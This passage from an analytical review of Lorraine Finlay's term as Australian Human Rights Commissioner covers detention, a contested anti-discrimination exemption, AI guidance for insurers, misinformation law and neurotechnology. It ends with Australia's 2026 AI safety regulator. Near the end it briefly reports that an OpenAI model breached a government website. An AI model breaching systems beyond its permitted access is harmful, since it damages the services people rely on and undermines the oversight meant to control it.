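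Finlay also told Mitchell in *SBS speaks to Human Rights Commissioner* that findings by UN experts showed Australia was not complying with key commitments it had made to the world. The experts, from the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention, toured the country for 12 days and found that its immigration detention regime, including a deal with Nauru to deport stateless people, breached fundamental human rights norms. They were also concerned about the large number of First Nations people in detention and punitive policies towards children. Authorities in the Northern Territory and Western Australia refused to let them inspect some facilities.

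Finlay served for only about six months under the government that appointed her, so for most of her term any criticism of federal policy was criticism of Labor. From a former Liberal candidate, such criticism would normally be weak evidence of independence. Detention is a better test than most subjects because Labor introduced mandatory detention in 1992 and both sides have kept it since, so a partisan commissioner would have had little to gain from raising it. The report on women also gives some support to Cash's prediction that Finlay would advocate for women, although it is not relevant to Tame's objection about consent law.

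### Modern slavery and antisemitism

Finlay had more practical experience with modern slavery than with her other priorities, but her own effect on it is also the hardest to isolate. The Commission credits her with "advancing protections against modern slavery". The biggest institutional change of those years came in 2024, when Parliament created a federal Anti-Slavery Commissioner, a separate office outside the Commission. Many organisations had campaigned for the office and the government had promised it before the 2022 election, so although Finlay may well have helped, its creation doesn't prove that she did.

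The same is true of antisemitism. After gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, Finlay called for a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, which can compel witnesses to give evidence. Jewish organisations and many others also called for one, and the federal government announced it in January 2026.

Dreyfus had warned that she would weaken protection from racist speech at a time of rising extremism. A Labor government was never likely to repeal section 18C, so nobody found out whether she would have supported a government that tried. But her call for a public inquiry shows that she didn't treat racism as a minor problem, and it fits her earlier argument that a society should bring racist ideas into the open.

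### The Lesbian Action Group's exemption

The prediction by just.equal came closest to being right. The Lesbian Action Group, based in Victoria, wanted to hold public events for "lesbians born female" only, which would exclude transgender women. The Sex Discrimination Act prohibits discrimination on the grounds of sex, sexual orientation and gender identity, but lets the Commission grant temporary exemptions. The group asked for a five-year exemption, which the Commission refused in 2023.

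At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Cash, by then in opposition, asked each commissioner how they had voted. Finlay said she had supported the exemption. OUTinPerth's *Senator Michaelia Cash grills Human Rights Commission* reports that de Kretser, who joined after the vote, said he had reviewed the refusal and agreed with it, and that Finlay had been the only member in favour. The Sex Discrimination Commissioner, Anna Cody, said she had opposed the application.

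The hearing came soon after *Tickle v Giggle*, in which the Full Federal Court found that a women-only app had discriminated against a transgender woman. An exemption permits something that the Act would otherwise prohibit, so the Commission had to decide whether this group had a good enough reason for one. The ruling therefore doesn't show that Finlay voted the wrong way.

The courts have not finally answered that question. The Administrative Review Tribunal upheld the Commission's refusal in January 2025, and the group appealed to the Federal Court. On 15 April 2026, in *Lesbian Action Group Inc v Australian Human Rights Commission* (2026), Justice Mark Moshinsky set aside the tribunal's decision, as AAP's *Lesbian group wins appeal in bid to exclude trans women* reported, and the case went back to the tribunal. The judgment did not grant the group an exemption, but it makes Finlay's position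 harder to dismiss as legally hopeless.

The vote is consistent with the priorities she announced in 2021. Freedom of association includes some freedom to choose whom to associate with, and a small group of lesbians may have reasons to meet alone that a large business would not. On the other side, the events would have been public and would have excluded transgender women, another small minority, because of a characteristic that the Act protects. Croome had predicted that Finlay would put arguments about freedom ahead of existing protections, and in this vote she did, but one vote doesn't show that she would do so "at every opportunity". She lost because the other commissioners could outvote her, a safeguard her critics said little about in 2021.

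### A federal Human Rights Act

The Commission campaigned for a Human Rights Act throughout Finlay's term. Under Croucher it published the *Free and Equal* report, a plan for reforming federal human rights and discrimination law. De Kretser named the Act as a key priority on the day he started. He repeated the call in the Commission's *Australian Human Rights Assessment 2026 shows urgent action needed*, saying the Act would build a culture of respect for rights and give people "power to act" against breaches.

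Finlay's view of a Human Rights Act while in office is less clear. She had distrusted bills of rights before 2021, and an Act was not among the goals she announced when she became commissioner. The two presidents led the public case for one. She may still have disagreed with it, or she may have left the subject to them. Each Human Rights Commissioner sets their own goals, so she was free to do either.

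Her emergency framework would have ministers and officials consider rights when they plan, and it could work with or without a new role for judges. A supporter of a Human Rights Act would reply that frightened governments can ignore a framework when it matters most, so people need a court to go to. The pandemic partly supports this reply, but Victoria and Queensland both imposed severe restrictions despite their human rights statutes, so a statute is not a complete safeguard either.

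### Departure

The Commission announced Finlay's departure in November 2026. Watson reported that the Commission praised her for making human rights education a priority through her work with schools, teachers and universities, and for advocating "a practical, people-centred approach". It listed her achievements as work on neurotechnology and freedom of thought, modern slavery, rights in emergencies, digital rights and fundamental freedoms.

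The farewell came from Finlay's employer, so it was not a neutral review, and it did not measure what her work had changed. Oddly, the achievements Watson reported did not include immigration detention, although Finlay had led repeated inspections and produced detailed findings in that area. Watson did not mention a new job for her. By 19 November, three days before the fifth anniversary of her start, the Commission had not announced a successor in its recent media releases.

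## How technology and AI became part of her work

Technology was not among the priorities Finlay announced when she took office. Her predecessor, Edward Santow, had made it a major part of his term, and it remained part of the office's work after he left.

### What Santow left behind

Santow's human rights and technology project took three years and included a national survey, expert roundtables and formal submissions. The Commission published the final report in May 2021, six months before Finlay started, and summarised it in *Australians Deserve Technology that Protects Human Rights* (2021). Its 38 recommendations included creating an AI Safety Commissioner and having governments and companies tell people when they used AI in decisions that affected them. Santow also called for a moratorium on some high-risk uses of facial recognition and on "black box" AI, systems whose decisions nobody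 can properly explain. iTnews' *Human Rights Commission calls for temporary ban on 'high-risk' govt facial recognition* reported that the facial recognition ban would last until new laws were ready.

The Commission had asked for resources to write guidelines on how discrimination law applies to decisions made with AI. This recommendation was less prominent than others, but it shaped Finlay's first year.

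Official descriptions of Finlay's work began to mention technology in 2022. Her speaker biography for an OECD conference on AI that year says she led the Australian Human Rights Commission's work on "human rights & technology". The Commission's *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022) lists "technology issues" among the Human Rights Commissioner's responsibilities. This could be a description of the office rather than of her own work, but the report also credits Finlay with forming partnerships with "key industries" to write guidance on AI. She was therefore working on the subject by June 2022, about seven months into her term.

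Funding was probably one reason she took up AI. The Commission ended that financial year with about 30% fewer staff than it started with, and its commissioners relied heavily on short-term outside funding. The AI partnerships depended on philanthropic and corporate support. A commissioner with few staff had good reason to choose a subject on which industry wanted help and would share the work.

### Guidance for insurers

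The Actuaries Institute, the professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, approached the Commission after the 2021 report. Together they produced the Commission's *Guidance Resource*, published in December 2022 with a foreword by Finlay. In a survey of the institute's members, over 70% of respondents were at least moderately concerned about breaching discrimination law when they used AI.

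Insurance is a hard case because insurers treat people differently on purpose. The federal Acts on age, disability and sex discrimination let them do so if they rely on reasonable actuarial or statistical data and the resulting treatment is reasonable. The Racial Discrimination Act has no such exemption. Even a pricing model that isn't given a customer's ethnicity can reflect it through a proxy such as postcode. If the model's prices disadvantage people of one ethnicity and the insurer can't show that its method is reasonable, this may be unlawful indirect discrimination.

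One case study in the guidance describes a life insurer that charges men more because they die younger on average. Men also do more of the dangerous jobs, so a model without data on occupations overcharges men who work in offices. The insurer could add occupations to its model, but the Commission thought the model might be lawful with or without them. The exemption requires "reasonableness, not perfection", so an insurer doesn't have to use every piece of data it holds.

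The guidance ends with eight tips. The first is the most technical. Insurers should work out how each protected characteristic relates to risk, and should never set prices directly by one that has no exemption, such as race. They may still use race inside a model to test whether their prices are indirectly discriminatory, so an insurer that wants to avoid racial bias may need racial data to find it. The other tips are more routine:

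- Check data for errors and for groups it represents badly.
- Help customers understand higher premiums and how to reduce them.
- Document pricing decisions.
- Give customers reasons where appropriate, and consider offering human review.
- Test and monitor models.
- Train staff in discrimination law.
- Get legal advice when unsure.

An insurer that follows the guidance can still lose in court, although a judge may take its compliance into account. The tips' stated purpose is to reduce the risk of "a successful discrimination claim", which serves the insurer more than the customer. Their interests mostly coincide, except when a price is unfair but lawful. Finlay said at the launch that the guidance's success would depend on how many questions it generated, according to the Actuaries Institute's *How confident are you that your insurance pricing or underwriting models are*. The Commission later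 produced a similar tool for banks, which appears beside the insurance guidance in *About human rights and technology*.

### Generative AI, misinformation and free speech

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Finlay's public writing on AI soon moved from pricing models to speech. In *‘Weaponised' AI an existential threat to truth, human rights*, Finlay (2023) compared generative AI to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*. She worried that anyone could now produce disinformation cheaply, such as the fake video in which Ukraine's president told his citizens to surrender. She also worried that whoever controls a chatbot can shape what its users believe, and cited draft Chinese rules requiring AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values".

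This was much closer to her old campaign against section 18C than insurance was. Santow's report had focused on unfair decisions by governments and companies, and Finlay added the fear that governments would use AI to control opinion. But she proposed few concrete remedies. She praised a voluntary network for responsible AI and asked government and business to show leadership, but didn't say what rule would have stopped the fake video.

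The following month, the government proposed a misinformation bill that would have given the media regulator power to enforce codes and standards on digital platforms. The draft covered false, misleading or deceptive content that was reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm, but exempted government-authorised content. Finlay publicly opposed it in August 2023. She thought its definitions were too broad, its threshold for harm was too low, and it left too much to the regulator and the platforms. The exemption also meant that an official statement could never count as misinformation, while criticism of it could.

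She was right about the exemption, and the government dropped it from the version it introduced in September 2024, which also defined misinformation more narrowly. The Commission acknowledged the improvements but still had concerns about free speech. In November 2024 the government abandoned the bill because it could not get it through the Senate.

Supporters of the bill pointed out that the regulator could not have ordered a platform to delete an ordinary user's post. But a platform that faces large fines for weak systems has a reason to delete doubtful posts, so the bill could have restricted lawful speech without any official asking for it. Only three months before she opposed the draft, Finlay had called AI disinformation an existential threat to truth. The two positions are compatible if an official arbiter of truth is the greater danger, but they leave her without much of an answer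 to disinformation from outside government.

The social media age limit raised a related problem. Since December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep Australians under 16 from holding accounts. The Commission had serious reservations about the law when Parliament passed it in 2024. It said the limit would restrict children's expression and access to information, that checking ages could affect everyone's privacy, and that a legal duty of care on platforms would be less restrictive. This was the Commission's position, and a separate commissioner covers children's rights, so it is weaker evidence of Finlay's own view than her opposition to the misinformation bill. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese regards the limit as a success. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) said that more than 20 countries had followed or were following Australia with their own age restrictions,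 though this measures the policy's popularity with governments, not its effect on children.

### From a safety commissioner to an AI Act

In July 2023 Finlay took up two of the more practical ideas from Santow's project. In *Australia needs to be a world leader in ethical AI* (Finlay, 2023), she asked the government to create an AI Safety Commissioner and businesses to carry out human rights impact assessments, which look for possible harm before a product goes into use. She also warned that AI could infer a person's health, political leanings or sexual orientation from ordinary data.

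She was more positive about the technology than this list suggests. Her main example of its benefits was facial recognition, which police in Delhi had used to reunite nearly 3,000 missing children with their parents in four days. Santow had wanted a moratorium on high-risk uses of the same technology. Their positions are compatible, but the emphasis is noticeably different. In an interview the following year, published as the Rule of Law Education Centre's *Transcript* (2024), she called herself "really excited and optimistic about AI".

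The Commission sent the government and Parliament several submissions over the same period. In mid-2023 it responded to the industry department's discussion paper on responsible AI and to a House of Representatives inquiry into generative AI in education. It told the inquiry that the technology could benefit students, including those with disability, but that schools should protect children's privacy and watch for bias. Later that year Australia's education ministers agreed on a national framework for generative AI in schools. The framework covers privacy, fairness and accountability but is not legally binding. In 2024 the Commission made a submission to a Senate inquiry into adopting AI. That November, the Senate committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI.

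The submission with the most at stake responded to the government's September 2024 proposal for ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and a way for people to challenge decisions. The government offered three ways to enact them: amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that worked through existing ones, or pass a separate AI Act. The Australian Human Rights Commission chose a separate Act, which it wanted to impose guardrails on high-risk uses, ban uses with unacceptable risks and require human oversight. It featured the submission on Finlay's profile page.

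The government did none of the three. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it set aside the mandatory guardrails and chose to rely mainly on existing laws, with a new AI Safety Institute to study risks and advise regulators. The institute's role resembles part of what Santow had wanted a safety commissioner to do, but it can't enforce anything.

### Neurotechnology and freedom of thought

*About Human Rights and Technology*, published by the Australian Human Rights Commission, lists neurotechnology first among Finlay's technology priorities, ahead of AI, virtual worlds and facial recognition. Neurotechnology means devices and software that read from or act on the brain and nervous system. The Commission published a background paper on it, *Protecting Cognition*, in March 2024. Finlay spoke about "mental privacy" at a privacy conference in 2025, according to the International Association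 of Privacy Professionals.

The argument starts from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the treaties that define human rights for the Commission. The covenant lets governments limit how people express their beliefs, for reasons such as public safety, but it protects what they think absolutely. Lawyers seldom had to work out what this protection covers, because nobody could observe another person's thoughts. Devices that read brain signals could make it necessary. Ordinary privacy law may not be enough if an employer can learn something about a worker's state of mind from a headset, or if a device can change that state. Privacy law usually lets people collect information if they have consent or a good enough reason, but an absolute right cannot be overridden for any reason.

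It is hard to decide what counts as a thought. Some mines already use caps that read truck drivers' brain waves to detect fatigue. If tiredness is a thought, an absolute right would seem to forbid a device that prevents crashes. If it isn't, companies will say their own devices also measure only attention or mood. A sensible line probably depends on what the device reveals, whether the worker can refuse it, and what the employer does with the results, but an absolute right was supposed to avoid such trade-offs.

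When Finlay's departure was announced, the Commission called this work "world-first", as Watson reported. It may have been a first for a national human rights body, but Chile had already amended its constitution to protect the brain in 2021. Still, this is the part of the technology portfolio that owes most to Finlay. The recommendations Santow highlighted in 2021 were about AI and facial recognition, and freedom of thought fits her lifelong interest in individual liberty much better than insurance pricing does.

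### Bias and the productivity objection

In August 2025 the government was about to hold a meeting on Australia's slow productivity growth, and many people hoped AI would help. Finlay warned in an interview that AI could also entrench racism and sexism, as reported in The Guardian's *Use of AI could worsen racism and sexism in Australia* (2025). Labor was divided at the time over how to respond to AI.

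The best argument against her position came from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser. That month it recommended that the government pause its work on mandatory guardrails until it had checked where existing laws fell short. Discrimination, privacy and consumer law already apply to companies that use AI. Additional rules cost money even where they add no protection, and they may lead firms to adopt useful tools later or not at all. Australia is also a small market, so a developer can launch elsewhere first.

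Finlay (2025) argued in *Embedding human rights into AI laws is good for business* that the guardrails would apply only to high-risk uses, so most businesses would hardly notice them. She also argued that clear rules would give companies the certainty they need to invest. Customers avoid products they don't trust, she added, and a biased product can cost its maker more than a safeguard would have. She agreed that new laws should complement existing ones but said the search for gaps "must not become an excuse for inaction", because privacy reform had been so slow that technology was overtaking it.

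Her examples support only part of this. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot within a day after it produced offensive content, Google's photo software mislabelled people of colour, and Amazon dropped a recruitment tool that disadvantaged women. These cases, all from 2018 or earlier, show that bias is real and embarrasses companies. But the companies acted without an AI Act, and all three remained leaders in AI. A biased system that nobody notices would be a better argument for regulation. A rejected job applicant usually can't tell that software ranked her lower because she is a woman, so she has no reason to complain and the employer has no scandal to fear. Mandatory testing would help her, but a right to sue afterwards might not.

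She also cited American states to show that Australia wouldn't be alone. Texas had indeed just passed an AI law. She wrote that Colorado "now requires" companies to assess high-risk systems, but its law had not yet taken effect, and later that month the state postponed it to June 2026. The delay slightly helps the other side's case, since Colorado's legislators also worried about the cost to business.

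### The article of 16 July 2026

On 15 July 2026 Albanese announced an Office of AI in his own department and a set of mandatory Australian Standards for AI. Large data centres would have to pay for new power supply and use water efficiently, and companies would not be able to train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised legislation early in 2027 and said priorities for consumer safety would follow within weeks. In his speech, Albanese said the government would not try to legislate for every risk, because that "only creates the risk of Australia missing out on investment altogether".

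Finlay (2026) replied the next day in *Human Rights Belong at the Centre of Australia’s AI Future*, calling the plan "a welcome step" but saying it lacked an important element. She argued that AI would affect who gets a job interview, who receives a service and whom a system flags as a risk. So she said the government should make human rights a "central and express part" of its plans, and ask who benefits, who bears the risk, who is accountable and whether people can challenge a decision. Albanese never mentioned human rights in his speech, although he talked about fairness and listed work under way on employment, children and online safety.

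Most of the article is about trust. She argued that people use technology when they believe it is fair and safe, and that they believe this when they know their rights are protected. Rights are therefore "not a barrier to economic success or innovation" but a foundation for both. The countries that do best may be those whose systems people are willing to rely on, even if other countries move faster.

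This is a reasonable answer to Albanese's worry about investment, but it depends on how people behave. A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that half of Australians used AI regularly while only 36% were willing to trust it, so evidently many people will use a chatbot they don't trust. Finlay's argument is stronger when AI assesses welfare claims or diagnoses illness, because people may be less willing to accept it for those purposes. But they often have no choice in those settings, so distrust may lead to anger at the government rather than lower use.

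Finlay also conceded more than she needed to with this argument. If rights should be protected because doing so encourages adoption, a biased system that people happily used would be acceptable. Finlay surely didn't believe that. She had never defended free speech on the ground that it raised productivity. It made sense to address the concerns of the government she was writing for, which had put investment first, but a person whom a system wrongly rejects has a complaint whether or not the economy grows.

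The 2026 article was less specific than the one from 2025. It did not mention an AI Act, bans or mandatory guardrails, so a minister could have agreed with all of it without changing the standards.

The government's plans grew over the next few months. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) reports that a September consultation paper proposed safety conditions for training the most advanced models, and that by late November the government had released draft bills on privacy and a digital duty of care. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Santow had asked for something like this in 2021, but a general statement in a privacy policy is much weaker than telling a job applicant that software assessed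 her application.

On 10 November, the day Watson reported Finlay's departure, Albanese announced mandatory safeguards and a new AI safety regulator. An OpenAI model had breached an Australian government website. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that companies would have to report security breaches and accept independent checks of their most advanced models. The regulator could penalise them, according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026). That is more power than the AI Safety Institute has. But the duties are aimed at hacking and dangerous models, and a recruitment tool could meet all of them and still be biased.
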